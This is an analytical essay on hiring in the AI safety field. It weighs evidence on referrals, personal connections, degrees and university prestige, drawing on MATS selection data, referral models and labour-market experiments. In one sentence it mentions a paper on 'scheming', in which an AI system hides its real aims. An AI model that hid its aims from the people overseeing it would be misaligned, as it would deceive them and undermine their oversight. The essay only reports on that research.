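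Fortune (2026) reported a more recent case. Gabriel Petersson left school at 17 to co-found an e-commerce data company and, at 22, was a researcher on OpenAI's video model, Sora. He argues that people can make up for missing credentials by showing their work. But he had already co-founded a start-up, so his career is better evidence that employers will overlook the lack of a degree than that they will notice a beginner's code.

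These stories also leave out people who published good work and heard nothing. To estimate how well the route works, an employer would have to count the applicants who relied on public projects and how many of them got interviews. Hobbhahn's blog posts are a more relevant example for AI safety, since they brought him invitations from people in the field. But a post reaches employers more easily when its author already belongs to the community that reads it.

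### The comparison with academia

Another defence of the field is that the alternatives exclude people too. It came up in response to *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, a 2022 essay by someone who had worked at an organisation connected with effective altruism (EA). The writer asks how many physicists share a house with the person who evaluates their grants, and suggests that such ties are common in EA organisations.

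A commenter called David replied that academic funders also exclude outsiders, by looking for scholarly qualifications, mostly from elite institutions, and favouring people who have learned how to write grant applications and appeal to reviewers. He called this "a different but also problematic failure mode". In EA, by contrast, he thought a newcomer could often attract attention, and perhaps funding, by posting something useful on its online forum. He expected people used to academic credentials to find EA more exclusive than it is, largely because they hadn't looked at the community before asking it for money.

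David based the comparison on his own experience of funders and said it might not generalise. It is about grants, so it only partly applies to jobs, but it identifies a real trade-off. An outsider can write a forum post in days, while a doctorate takes years. But universities publish what a doctorate requires, whereas a newcomer to EA has to find out which forum matters and what its readers consider useful.

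The essay's author accepted that David probably knew more about academia and other philanthropy, but thought EA should try to depend less on connections even if it was already more open than those fields. An employer can also select for both credentials and connections. A doctoral student at a well-known university gets a credential and, often, a supervisor who knows someone at the organisation where the student wants to work.

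## The case that hiring favours insiders and prestige

Critics of hiring through contacts and credentials think the field misses good candidates this way and hires people who tend to agree with one another.

### Relying on personal connections

*EA is too reliant on personal connections*, the 2022 essay that prompted David's comparison with academia, draws on its writer's time in the part of EA concerned with risks to human survival. Much of the evidence was about funding. Many large donors took no open applications, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, expected to find most of its grants through "proactive searching and networking". A grant manager at one funder the writer had listed as closed corrected this, replying that it did take applications and would love to get more.

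The writer had no comparative data on how close EA funders are to the people they fund, couldn't think of a way to measure it, and said they were least confident about this part of the essay. They were more confident that relying on connections becomes harmful at some point, but didn't claim to know whether EA had reached that point.

Some of the harm would fall on the organisations themselves. People find it harder to see the faults in a friend's views, and awkward to mention the ones they do see. People in the same circle also tend to have similar skills and come from similar places. An organisation that assumes everyone shares its values may have no safeguards if it hires someone who doesn't.

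Connections also become less useful as a field grows. The writer expected that people who relied on connections would become less effective, or that the community would split into groups small enough for all their members to know each other. The concern was reasonable, since no MATS mentor could have known more than a small fraction of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026.

The essay proposed modest changes. It suggested that grantmakers take more open applications, that hiring managers advertise in more places and be less dismissive of people from outside EA, and that EA groups hold joint events with communities that share some of their interests. The writer thought these steps looked good but that most could have drawbacks, and wanted to keep using personal connections, but to use them less.

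### Shared values and shared friends

A commenter called Chris thought the essay undervalued "value alignment", meaning that staff share the organisation's aims. He argued that organisations drift back towards ordinary behaviour unless they act to prevent it. He agreed that a bigger movement would have to rely less on relationships, but saw no reason to accept the drawbacks of that now.

The writer answered that sharing values is different from knowing the same people. Employers often look for people who share their values through people they know, and the writer agreed that this mostly works. But the writer thought employers would make fewer bad hires if they looked for direct evidence that a candidate cares about the mission instead of relying on a friend of a friend. Their own career was an example, since they shared EA's values but did not belong to its community when they joined BERI,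 an organisation that works on existential risk.

Chris replied that EA members bring useful ways of thinking as well as commitment. The writer guessed that about half of the similarity employers notice is shared jargon and ways of speaking. Neither had data, so the exchange doesn't settle how much weight membership deserves. To act on the distinction, an employer would have to tell useful thinking and commitment apart from shared jargon. The short note that Google DeepMind's safety team invites from applicants is one attempt to do this.

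Another commenter had applied to a programme that preferred a reference from someone its head organiser knew. The programme rejected them twice, though they couldn't tell whether the reference was the reason. An organiser has good reason to prefer references they know how to interpret, but this preference also favours applicants within the organiser's circle.

### Funders, staff and ideas

Hiring from a small circle may also make the research worse. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is mainly about this risk. The article appeared in Transformer, an AI publication whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

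Familiarity does save time, according to the article. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for his new team, Dovetail, said he has to vet a stranger from the internet, but with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". AI safety was also a very small field for about a decade, so it's unsurprising that its members know each other.

Transformer uses METR to show how closely employers and funders overlap. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. It has also hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy (another funder) and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When the article appeared, Christiano was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient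 Giving.

These ties are at one organisation, METR, and Transformer doesn't say what share of the staff have them. Some of the ties have an obvious explanation, since an organisation that tests frontier models benefits from people who have helped to build them. Transformer's sources also thought that people generally handle the resulting tensions in good faith.

Funding is concentrated too, as Zurek's estimate of Coefficient Giving's share suggests. Transformer puts the funder's grants for work on advanced AI at more than $205 million since January 2024. Such concentration can hurt a candidate even if every decision-maker is fair. Suppose a good candidate has a 10% chance of an offer from each of ten employers. If the employers judge independently, the chance of at least one offer is 65%. If all ten call the same former colleague and follow that person's opinion, the chance stays at 10%,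 because all ten decisions depend on one opinion.

Critics think that favouring insiders and prestige also harms research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

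Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims. The paper notes that a small, overlapping set of researchers wrote most of the work claiming to find such behaviour, and it warns of groupthink. These are serious criticisms of the research, but they are only indirect evidence about hiring, because a field that recruited only strangers could still concentrate on the topics its funders and largest employers prefer.

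### Universities and former employers

The critics offer much less evidence about prestige than about personal ties. Neither the 2022 essay nor Transformer gives the number of AI safety staff who attended elite universities, and Anthropic's figure for staff with PhDs doesn't show where they studied.

In *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied tenured and tenure-track academics at 368 US universities from 2011 to 2020. About a fifth of universities had trained 80% of the academics with US doctorates, and five universities had trained more than one in eight of them. It would therefore not be unusual for a research field if a high share of people in AI safety came from famous universities.

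Small employers also seem to draw on few universities, however they hire. If an organisation has 40 researchers and each trained at a different university, 80% of them come from 32 universities, which is less than 9% of 368. As with PhDs, the share of staff from famous universities means little unless it is compared with the share among applicants.

The same applies to former employers. METR's staff list can show that people from frontier companies get hired there, but not how an equally able candidate from elsewhere would have done.

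### The closed-loop argument

Gender is easier to study because employers' team pages give some indication of it and economists have run experiments on whom men and women refer. *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a 2026 post, uses gender to argue that referrals keep the same people in control of the field.

The writer, a product designer who works on AI and animal welfare, posted under a pseudonym so that readers couldn't identify the organisations, which means outsiders can't check the account or hear the organisations' side. The writer mainly complains that one AI safety organisation rejected them from its programmes three times in nine months, yet featured their independent work in its fundraising material and later asked them to volunteer to help with graphic design.

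The writer argues more broadly that a movement can't both run on personal connections and claim to allocate resources by measured impact. Supporters of referrals would disagree, because they think a trusted colleague's opinion is one of the better measures of a candidate's likely impact. The argument therefore depends on whether referred people do better work.

The post also counts the women at two organisations. At one that had turned the writer down for a design job, 2 of 31 technical employees, excluding the chief executive and chief operating officer, were women. At the organisation that wanted a volunteer, 2 of 12 fellows were women. For comparison, the writer cites a survey in which EA was 71% male.

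The count from the group of 31 is stronger evidence than the fellowship's count from a group of 12. If 29% of suitable candidates were women and gender made no difference to selection, a group of 12 would include two or fewer women about 28% of the time, so the fellowship's figure is unremarkable. A group of 31 would include two or fewer only about 0.2% of the time.

But EA as a whole may be the wrong comparison for technical jobs. If women were 15% of suitable candidates, two or fewer in 31 would happen about 14% of the time. The writer also looked up these organisations after they had turned the writer down, so they aren't a random sample of employers. Without applicant figures, the counts can't distinguish biased selection from a shortage of women applying.

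### If most people refer their own gender

The post then discusses how referrals would affect a movement that is already 70% male if three out of four people refer someone of their own gender. The writer's guess is "a closed loop of mostly men".

Suppose men are a share p of the staff, a man refers another man with probability m, and a woman refers another woman with probability w. If everyone makes one referral, the share of men among the people referred is

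pm + (1 − p)(1 − w).

If 70% of staff are men, and men and women each make 75% of their referrals to people of their own gender, 60% of the people referred are men (0.525 from men's referrals plus 0.075 from women's). If those people replace the staff and make referrals at the same rates, the share of men falls to 55%, then to 52.5%, and keeps approaching half. The share falls because there are more men to begin with, so more referrals go from men to women than from women to men.

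Rubineau and Fernandez (2015), in *Tipping points*, work out the general case. The mix stops changing when men refer as many women as women refer men. At that point the share of men is

(1 − w) / (2 − m − w).

If m and w are equal, the staff end up half men and half women, however strongly people favour their own gender, unless nobody ever refers someone of the other gender. Gradual staff turnover slows the change but doesn't alter the final split.

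The post gives no source for "three out of four". The figure matches one in *Gender homophily in job referrals* (Hederos and Sandberg, 2022), which the pair later published in a journal with two co-authors (Hederos, Sandberg and colleagues, 2025). Homophily is people's tendency to know, and so to refer, others like themselves. In 2015 the researchers asked 454 students at a Swedish business school to name a fellow student for a real part-time job at a public relations and media company. Anyone whose candidate got the job would receive 5,000 Swedish kronor.

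Almost three out of four participants named someone of their own gender, and both men and women showed a strong preference for doing so. Each participant also listed five friends at the school. Who these friends were seemed to be an important cause of the pattern, while differences in how participants valued skills did not.

The Swedish study therefore supports the number in the post but not the conclusion, because a mostly male staff would move towards balance if men and women favoured their own sex about equally. The conclusion holds only if men favour men more than women favour women. The table applies several combinations of these habits to a staff that is 70% male.

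| Referral habits | Men who refer men | Women who refer women | Men among first referrals | Share of men in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in the post | 75% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| US survey, 2012, referrals to own employer | 78% | 76% | 62% | 52% |
| Malawi experiment | 77% | 43% | 71% | 71% |
| Invented example | 85% | 50% | 74.5% | 77% |

The US figures come from a nationally representative survey that Rubineau and Fernandez report. Men's referral habits are similar in the first three rows, so the results differ mostly because of how often women refer women.

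### When the people referred don't apply

These calculations assume that everyone who gets a referral applies. The Swedish study counted names on a form, and some of those people might not have wanted the job. Rubineau and Fernandez extend their model to allow for this, and part of the closed-loop argument still holds in the extended version.

Suppose half of the wider labour market is female, but 70% of the people who answer an open advertisement are men. Women are then 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, times as likely as men to apply. If 70% of staff are male and everyone favours their own gender 75% of the time, they will again suggest 60 men for every 40 women. If all 60 men apply, only about 17 of the women will. Men would then make up 78% of referred applicants, and about 82% if the process continued for long enough. Referrals now produce a more male pool than the open advertisement, even though men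 and women favour their own gender equally.

Rubineau and Fernandez regard the figures for open applicants as an upper limit on this effect, because employers' advertisements also influence who applies. Encouragement from a friend might also persuade some women to apply who would have ignored an advertisement.

Employers can influence how often different staff make referrals. In this example, each woman would have to make about 2.3 times as many referrals as each man to bring the share of men back down to 70%. That is a lot to ask of the women on a mostly male staff, though a smaller increase would still reduce the share of men.

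Referrals can move real employers towards gender balance or away from it. Rubineau and Fernandez studied a US call centre where women were 70.1% of staff and 65.0% of open applicants. According to their model, referrals would take women's share of staff to 70.6%, slightly further from balance. At a large multinational, women were 47.6% of staff and only 40.2% of open applicants, and referrals would take their share of staff to 49.8%, closer to balance. Advertising there would bring in a smaller share of women than the staff's contacts would.

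*Network Recruitment and the Glass Ceiling* (Fernandez and Rubineau, 2019), a later study of two companies, found that referrals reduced segregation overall but were worse for women at higher levels. AI safety organisations particularly want people who can lead research, so an average across all jobs could hide a problem in the roles that matter most to them.

Hiring through networks can also reduce segregation, according to research described by Linköping University (2021). Through a "Trojan-horse mechanism", a person who leaves a workplace where they were in the minority is likely to be followed by former colleagues from the majority. For example, a man who leaves a mostly female team may bring women to his next employer.

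### The same sum for prestige

Rubineau and Fernandez's basic formula works for any two groups, including graduates of famous universities and everyone else. Suppose these graduates make up 40% of an organisation's staff and 10% of the people able to do its work. They make 60% of their referrals to fellow graduates of famous universities, and their colleagues make 20% of theirs to such graduates. The graduates then receive 36% of all referrals at first, and their share eventually settles at 33%.

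Insiders' share falls, so their advantage doesn't keep growing, but in the long run they still get more than three times as many referrals as their share of capable candidates would suggest. Critics need to show only that equally able outsiders get fewer referrals year after year, not that insiders' share is growing. These numbers are invented, and testing the claim would require an employer to record who referred whom.

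### A recruitment drive in Malawi

The best-known experiment on referrals and gender comes from outside AI safety. For *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018) worked with a research organisation in Malawi that wanted to hire survey interviewers, and particularly more women. Its flyers attracted 816 applicants, 38% of them women. Each applicant took a written test and a practical test, in which they interviewed an actor who gave implausible answers.

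Afterwards, each applicant could refer one friend or relative for the same kind of job. The researchers randomly told applicants to refer a man, a woman, or a person of either sex. They paid some applicants a fixed fee of 1,000 or 1,500 kwacha for the referral, and paid others 1,800 kwacha if the person they referred scored well enough to qualify and 500 if not. The largest payment was about a day's wage for the job.

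Among applicants who could choose freely whom to refer, 77% of men's referrals were men and 43% of women's were women. Women made up 30% of the people referred, compared with 38% of those who answered the flyers. Among qualified people, the shares were 28% and 35%.

The men did know suitable women. When told to refer a woman, they found someone as often as men told to refer a man, and the women they referred were about as likely to qualify as the men. This differs from the Swedish result, where friendships seemed to explain much of the pattern. It suggests that recruiters who ask contacts for names, as SaferAI's do, could ask specifically for women, or for people outside the contact's usual circle.

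A performance bonus didn't change men's preference much. They referred women 21% of the time with the bonus and 23% with a fixed fee. The bonus improved the quality of referrals when men had to refer other men, but not when they had to refer women or could choose either. The researchers couldn't tell whether men were worse at judging women's ability or found it harder to persuade the most able women to apply.

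Beaman and colleagues point out that their referrers were job applicants, not employees, and might have hesitated to recommend a strong rival. They found no sign of this in a version of the experiment that made the competition more obvious, but the estimates were imprecise. Relations between men and women in Malawi also differ from those in London or California, though they argue that studies in richer countries mostly show women gaining less from networks too.

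Women's referral habits vary most between settings. *Gender Bias in Job Referrals*, a laboratory experiment in which people had equal numbers of male and female contacts, found that women tended to favour women while men paid little attention to gender. Such habits would increase women's share. The 71% in the Malawi row of the table is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody can tell which pattern AI safety resembles without recording its referrals.

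*Job Market Inequality* reports that firms rely more on referrals when employees' work is hard to monitor, and that women then get fewer interviews and offers because they have weaker referral networks. AI safety employers describe research as similarly hard to monitor, so supporters' reason for relying on trusted contacts could also be a reason to expect unequal access.

### Acquaintances on LinkedIn

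A critic also has to show that contacts themselves help people get jobs, since well-connected people might be better candidates anyway. An experiment can settle this in a way that comparing people with many and few contacts can't.

*A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied the algorithm that suggests people a member may know, so that some members saw more suggestions from outside their close circle than others. Over five years, the experiments covered more than 20 million people, who made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

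Weak ties led to more job moves than strong ones, up to a point. Moderately weak ties helped most when tie strength was measured by how many contacts two people shared, but the weakest ties helped most when it was measured by how much they interacted. Weak ties were more useful in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, while strong ties were more useful in less digital industries.

This is good evidence that contacts themselves affect who gets a job, which counts against the view that a network adds little once a candidate has the skills. It is more encouraging for newcomers, who may gain more from a few acquaintances in different organisations than from a close group of friends. Acquaintances are also easier to make.

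Weak ties probably help candidates less in AI safety than the LinkedIn results suggest. An acquaintance can mention a vacancy or make a referral, but employers in the field say they most trust calibrated references from people who have worked with the candidate, which an acquaintance can't give.

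## Do referrals, references and degrees predict good work?

Supporters and critics of vouching agree that employers give insiders' opinions a lot of weight. Their first disagreement is over whether this helps employers find people who do better work.

The only public AI safety data on whether referrals, references and degrees predict good work come from MATS. The data link the type of referee to mentors' choices for the summer 2026 cohort and to mentor evaluations for the previous cohort.

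### Referees and selection at MATS

In summer 2026, 250 applicants to MATS had at least one referee whom MATS's AI labeller classified as affiliated with an AI safety organisation. Mentors' teams ranked 49 of these applicants (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of all other applicants.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. "Everyone else" includes 412 people with no labelled referee, and teams ranked only three of them. Many had probably failed an early screen before they submitted any references. Teams ranked about 8.9% of the 1,541 applicants who gave references but had no referee in AI safety. An applicant with a referee in the field was therefore a little over twice as likely to make a team's list, and with this many applicants the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

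About three quarters of ranked applicants (140 of 189) had no referee in AI safety, and teams passed over four out of five applicants who had one.

The higher rate may come partly from what the referees wrote, since reviewers read references at the last stage. MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers are "significant signals of fit". But someone whose referee works at a safety organisation has probably done a safety project there, so the label also identifies people with relevant experience. MATS wants to keep using it as an easy way to tell whether a person is already in the field.

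Among the 791 applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage, the label was a weak guide to mentors' choices. Suppose someone had to guess which of two applicants a team had ranked. Picking the one with a referee in AI safety, and tossing a coin if that didn't separate them, would give the right answer about 57% of the time. Using every type of referee and the number of references would raise this to 63%. The language model's rubric score did slightly better, at 68%, according to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*

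### How fellows with these referees performed

MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* repeats the comparison for 86 fellows in the previous cohort. The table shows their average mentor evaluations, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10, beside the summer 2026 ranking rates, which exclude applicants who gave no references. The numbers in brackets are counts of fellows.

| Where a referee worked | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, others with references | Evaluation, with such a referee | Evaluation, without |
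|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 8.9% | 7.65 (32) | 7.31 (54) |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 9.7% | 7.18 (40) | 7.67 (46) |
| University, other science or engineering | 9.7% | 10.6% | 7.90 (9) | 7.38 (77) |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% | 10.4% | 7.44 (10) | 7.44 (76) |
| Government or policy organisation | 12.2% | 10.2% | 7.30 (5) | 7.45 (81) |
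| AI industry | 10.2% | 10.4% | 7.19 (21) | 7.52 (65) |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 11.6% | 7.15 (5) | 7.46 (81) |

The commentary in MATS treats referees from government, policy and industry as a bad sign for ranking, but its counts support this only for industries other than AI. Applicants with a government or policy referee did slightly better than others.

Fellows with a referee in AI safety scored about a third of a point higher than the rest. MATS doesn't say how widely individual scores varied, but its *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that 25–35% of fellows in each cohort scored at least 8, which implies a standard deviation of about one point. With groups of 32 and 54, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.45 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or more than double the observed one.

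Fellows with references from machine-learning academics received evaluations about half a point lower. This fits employers' complaint that professors praise all their students, but there are other possible explanations. A fellow has only two referees, so someone who names two academics cannot also name one in AI safety, and the two gaps may partly reflect the same difference. Mentors also rate fellows on their knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission, and students from ordinary machine-learning laboratories may start behind on these. The gap may also be due to chance, since testing seven types of referee would produce at least one gap past the usual 1-in-20 threshold about 30% of the time even if the type made no difference.

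MATS then checked whether having a referee in AI safety helped predict mentor evaluations once its reviewers' scores were taken into account. For 59 of the fellows, it had scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. These scores alone explained 18.3% of the variation in mentor evaluations, and the figure was still 18.3% after adding whether the fellow had a referee in AI safety.

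The reviewers' scores, especially for motivation, probably already reflected whatever the label indicated. With a sample of only 59, the label could still explain up to about 6% more of the variation, so this result doesn't show that it is useless. But the result gives little support to MATS's recommendation to show reviewers the label more prominently. If reviewers then gave the label more weight, it would predict ranking better in the next cohort without predicting performance any better.

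### Judging people the mentors chose

These evaluations cover only people whom MATS admitted, so range restriction may hide some of the value of references. The rubric score illustrates the problem. MATS reports that across all 1,683 empirical applicants, an applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than an unranked one in 82% of random pairs, compared with 68% among those who reached the last stage. Part of the higher figure is automatic, because people with low scores rarely reached the mentors.

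Some applicants also took a take-home test designed by Anthropic. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the correlation between rubric and test scores was only 0.05 among the 87 people who had both, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. These 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the rubric might predict test scores much better among applicants in general.

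Selecting on several signals at once may also distort the comparison of referees. If mentors preferred applicants with a referee in AI safety, those without one needed stronger work or better interviews to get in. The gap between the two groups would then be smaller among fellows than among all applicants.

Evaluations can also help detect favouritism. If mentors had lowered their standards for people with familiar referees, those fellows should have done worse than the rest. They did slightly better, which counts against heavy favouritism.

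Mild favouritism is harder to rule out. The employer in the earlier worked example makes an offer when a candidate's estimated quality is at least 1.2. The people it selects with a calibrated reference have an average quality of 1.58, compared with 1.41 for those it selects on an interview alone, because better evidence lets it find more of the outstanding candidates. If it lowered the bar to 1.0 only for candidates with a reference, it would make about 50% more offers to that group, and the group's average would fall to 1.41, the same as for those selected on an interview alone. Anyone comparing the two averages would then conclude that the employer had treated both groups equally.

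The scores may also be biased because mentors usually helped to choose the fellows they evaluate. They have reason to want those choices to look good, and some will know the referees. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor explains 60–69% of the variation in the four ratings each mentor gives. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating, though some fellows may be better at everything. A fellow who already talks like an AI safety researcher could get higher ratings from a halo effect without doing better research.

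Other reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes, which offers a partial check on mentors' scores. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between these grades and mentor evaluations was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. If both measured the same quality and half the variation in each were noise, the correlation would be about 0.5. The plan grades may be the worse measure, since they had almost no relation to later publications either, or they may measure something mentors don't look for. Either way, they do little to confirm that mentors' scores are accurate.

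### One mentor's trainees

MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* identifies 23 summer 2026 applicants as trainees of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and mentor who already knew their work and had called CV screening noisy. Nine of them passed the language model's rubric and 14 failed.

Mentors' teams ranked five of the nine applicants who passed (56%) and eight of the 14 who failed (57%). They ranked 19% of all empirical applicants who reached the last stage. They ranked none of the other 892 empirical applicants the rubric had rejected.

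Supporters of vouching could say that a mentor had seen these people work and knew things that a rubric for their written materials would miss. Nanda's selection also includes a work test of about 12 hours, according to MATS. Critics could answer that the 892 others had no mentor to bring them back after they failed, and that some of them might also have impressed someone who watched them work.

We can't settle this from the rankings, because Nanda runs his own selection process alongside the central one. MATS attributes the rankings of the eight "mostly" to that process, so they are largely one mentor's decisions about his own trainees rather than other mentors' agreement with him. The groups of nine and 14 are also too small for their nearly identical percentages to mean much. For the 14 who failed, the plausible range is 33% to 79%.

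It isn't clear how badly the 14 failed. In its commentary, MATS says they were clearly below the cut-off, but it gives the cut-off as 0.00 and their average score as 2.12, which can't both be right if they are on the same scale. In the table, their average is higher than that of the other rejected applicants (1.78) and lower than that of everyone who reached the last stage (2.46), so some of them may have been close to passing.

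Evaluations of the trainees' work could eventually help show whether they were selected because of better information about them or because of favouritism, but only if someone other than Nanda did the scoring. Ideally, reviewers would grade the finished projects without knowing who trained the fellows or how they got in.

### Referred workers in other jobs

Experiments in other industries avoid some of these problems. *Why the Referential Treatment?* (Pallais and Sands, 2016) reports three on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. Pallais and Sands hired workers, asked them for referrals, and then hired the people referred and a random sample of applicants who had no referral. They didn't try to pick the most promising applicants as an ordinary employer would, so range restriction is much less of a concern.

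The first job was to test an airline website by answering questions every other day for 12 days, according to the experiments' entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Four months later, the researchers offered both groups a different job under another firm's name, answering questions about musicians' Twitter pages for five days. They didn't contact the referrers about this job, which attracted 173 referred workers and 92 others.

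Referred workers did better in both jobs than other workers with similar CVs. *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that they were about 11 percentage points more likely to submit work on time and 20 points more likely to continue with the job. The most informative referrals came from people who performed well themselves and were close to the person they recommended.

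This supports employers who seek references from good former colleagues instead of acquaintances.

Pallais and Sands also tested whether people work harder when a friend's reputation is at stake. They told some referrers that their own promotion might depend on how well the person they had recommended performed, and sent them daily reports on that person's work. This made no detectable difference.

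In another experiment, pairs of workers wrote slogans for public service announcements. Each partner knew one requirement that the slogan had to meet, so the two had to share information. Referred workers did much better when paired with the person who had referred them than with someone else's referrer. An AI safety researcher might get a more effective team by hiring a former collaborator than by hiring an equally able stranger. But the tasks were short, and two strangers might work together just as well after a few months.

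The jobs on oDesk mostly tested diligence and communication. They are poor evidence about research taste.

The benefits of referrals are less consistent in personnel records from nine large call-centre, trucking and high-technology firms, which cover a wider range of work. Referred workers were substantially less likely to quit but about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, though they had fewer accidents in trucking and produced more patents in high technology. *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) likewise lists lower turnover as a possible benefit, but only "possibly higher productivity".

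Of these results, the patents are closest to research. They fit the view that insiders can recognise promising researchers, though referred workers might also get jobs where patents are more common. The firms were more likely to hire referred applicants than others with similar skills, so this comparison has the same weakness as the MATS averages. Equal productivity among the people hired doesn't prove that the firms held every applicant to the same standard.

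In the largest trial of referrals, *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned the 238 stores of a European grocery chain to a control group or one of four kinds of referral programme. The trial lasted 13 months and covered more than 10,000 workers. One programme only encouraged referrals, while the others also paid bonuses of up to 40% of a month's take-home pay if both the referrer and the new hire stayed at least five months.

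Referred workers had 45% lower attrition than similar workers without a referral. They were also absent less often, but that difference could have been due to chance. Larger referral bonuses brought in more referrals but narrowed the gap in attrition. A large bonus may lead workers to recommend less suitable friends.

This is some reason to be cautious about payments such as Pivotal's $1,000 for recommending a successful fellow. The risk is probably smaller at Pivotal, because recommended candidates face several rounds of selection, whereas the grocery chain hired 97% of referred applicants during the trial. A careless recommendation also earns nothing unless Pivotal's selectors make the same mistake.

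In a study of supermarkets, a referral programme reduced overall staff turnover by about 15%, even though referred workers made up at most 5% of hires. Friebel and colleagues attribute about 95% of the savings to workers who weren't referred staying longer, which they did even in stores where nobody made a referral. Staff surveys suggested that workers liked being involved in hiring. An AI safety organisation might get a similar benefit by asking more of its staff to help with hiring, even if they mostly assess candidates they have never met. The study doesn't show that referred candidates would do better research.

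### Letters for graduate students

Graduate admissions resemble selection for AI safety fellowships more closely, since both depend on predicting who will become a good researcher. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD programme between 2013 and 2019. Each applicant had at least three referees, who wrote letters and rated the applicant on four five-point scales.

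The researchers combined the ratings and features of the letters' wording into a referees' score, and made a second score from applicants' results on the GRE, a standardised entrance exam. The referees' score had more influence on who got into a top-ten programme. Both scores were associated with later becoming an assistant professor at a top economics department. Once the researchers accounted for the rank of each person's PhD programme, only the referees' score was still associated with getting such a job.

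This study has an important advantage over MATS's analysis because its results don't depend only on the people one programme chose. The researchers also looked up what happened to the programme's applicants who studied elsewhere.

Bai and colleagues also compared referees who wrote several letters with those who wrote one. Frequent writers had more influence on admission, their ratings followed applicants' exam scores more closely, and they were less likely to give everyone top marks. This is good evidence for calibrated references, because a committee that sees many ratings from one referee can learn how generous that person is.

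Referees who wrote many letters also tended to be more prominent economists, and the number of such economists is limited. A student at a less famous university may have an equally accurate referee whom the committee doesn't know. Better evidence for the committee can therefore make access less equal for applicants, as expected from the worked example.

A job at a famous department is an imperfect measure of good work, because hiring committees also read letters and may recognise the same names as the admissions committee. If a prominent referee's name helps a student at both stages, letters from prominent referees will predict success even if those referees are no better at spotting talent. Bai and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Grove and Wu that used publications instead, and it also found that students with more prominent referees did better in the long run. But a prominent referee may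 have helped a student publish as well as predicted that the student would.

Letters can also carry bias. Dutt and colleagues, in another study that Bai and colleagues review, examined 1,224 recommendation letters for postdoctoral fellowships in the geosciences. Women were half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one, and the writer's gender didn't explain the difference. In the economics data, gender had no significant effect on admission after the researchers controlled for applicants' measured quality. But if the letters contribute to that measure, controlling for it may hide bias in them.

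### Degrees, universities and publications

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether degree level predicts mentor evaluations, but only in combination with coding-test scores and counts of applicants' skills. For the two later cohorts, it also includes reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

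All the features together explained 7.7% of the variation in evaluations in the first cohort, 33.9% in the second and 26.4% in the third. The commentary's claim that they explained less than 25% in every cohort is wrong for the second and third. Degree level alone can't have explained more than 7.7% in the first cohort, so its correlation with evaluations there was at most about 0.28.

Even these figures are too high, because MATS fitted its model and measured its accuracy on the same people. The later models used nine features for only 67 and 55 fellows. Nine columns of random numbers would have explained about 14% and 17% of the variation. The usual correction reduces the two results to about 23% and 12%. Range restriction has the opposite effect, so application features may predict more among all applicants than among fellows.

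MATS's records can't show whether its mentors favour people with doctorates. In its applicant data, the share with a doctorate rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then drops to 8% in summer 2026. The degree levels for that cohort add up to only about 75%, so many applicants' degrees may be missing. The share with only a bachelor's degree has grown, according to the commentary, but in the table it falls from 44% to 35%.

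Older research on hiring for many kinds of jobs doesn't provide a reliable figure either. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier reviews had corrected too strongly for range restriction. They concluded that hiring methods predict performance "considerably" less well than people had thought. Other specialists have disputed their advice not to correct most studies that test existing staff. According to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, the new calculations didn't cover reference checks or years of education because the old studies lacked the necessary details.

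One study gives more direct evidence on university prestige. It followed 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries, who spent two months in online teams doing consulting projects for real companies. Their universities ranged from the top ten in the world to about 20,000th. The researchers wrote in the NZ Herald that university rank predicted performance "only to a degree". After they controlled for age, gender and year of study, students performed about 1.9% better for every 1,000 places higher their university ranked, according to NYSSCPA's *Workers from elite schools perform better but only slightly* (2020).

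At that rate, a student from the 50th-ranked university would do about 2% better than one from the 1,050th. An employer who rejects the second candidate because of their university is relying on a very small average difference. But the relationship might be steeper near the top of the ranking, and consulting in a student team is quite different from leading a research project.

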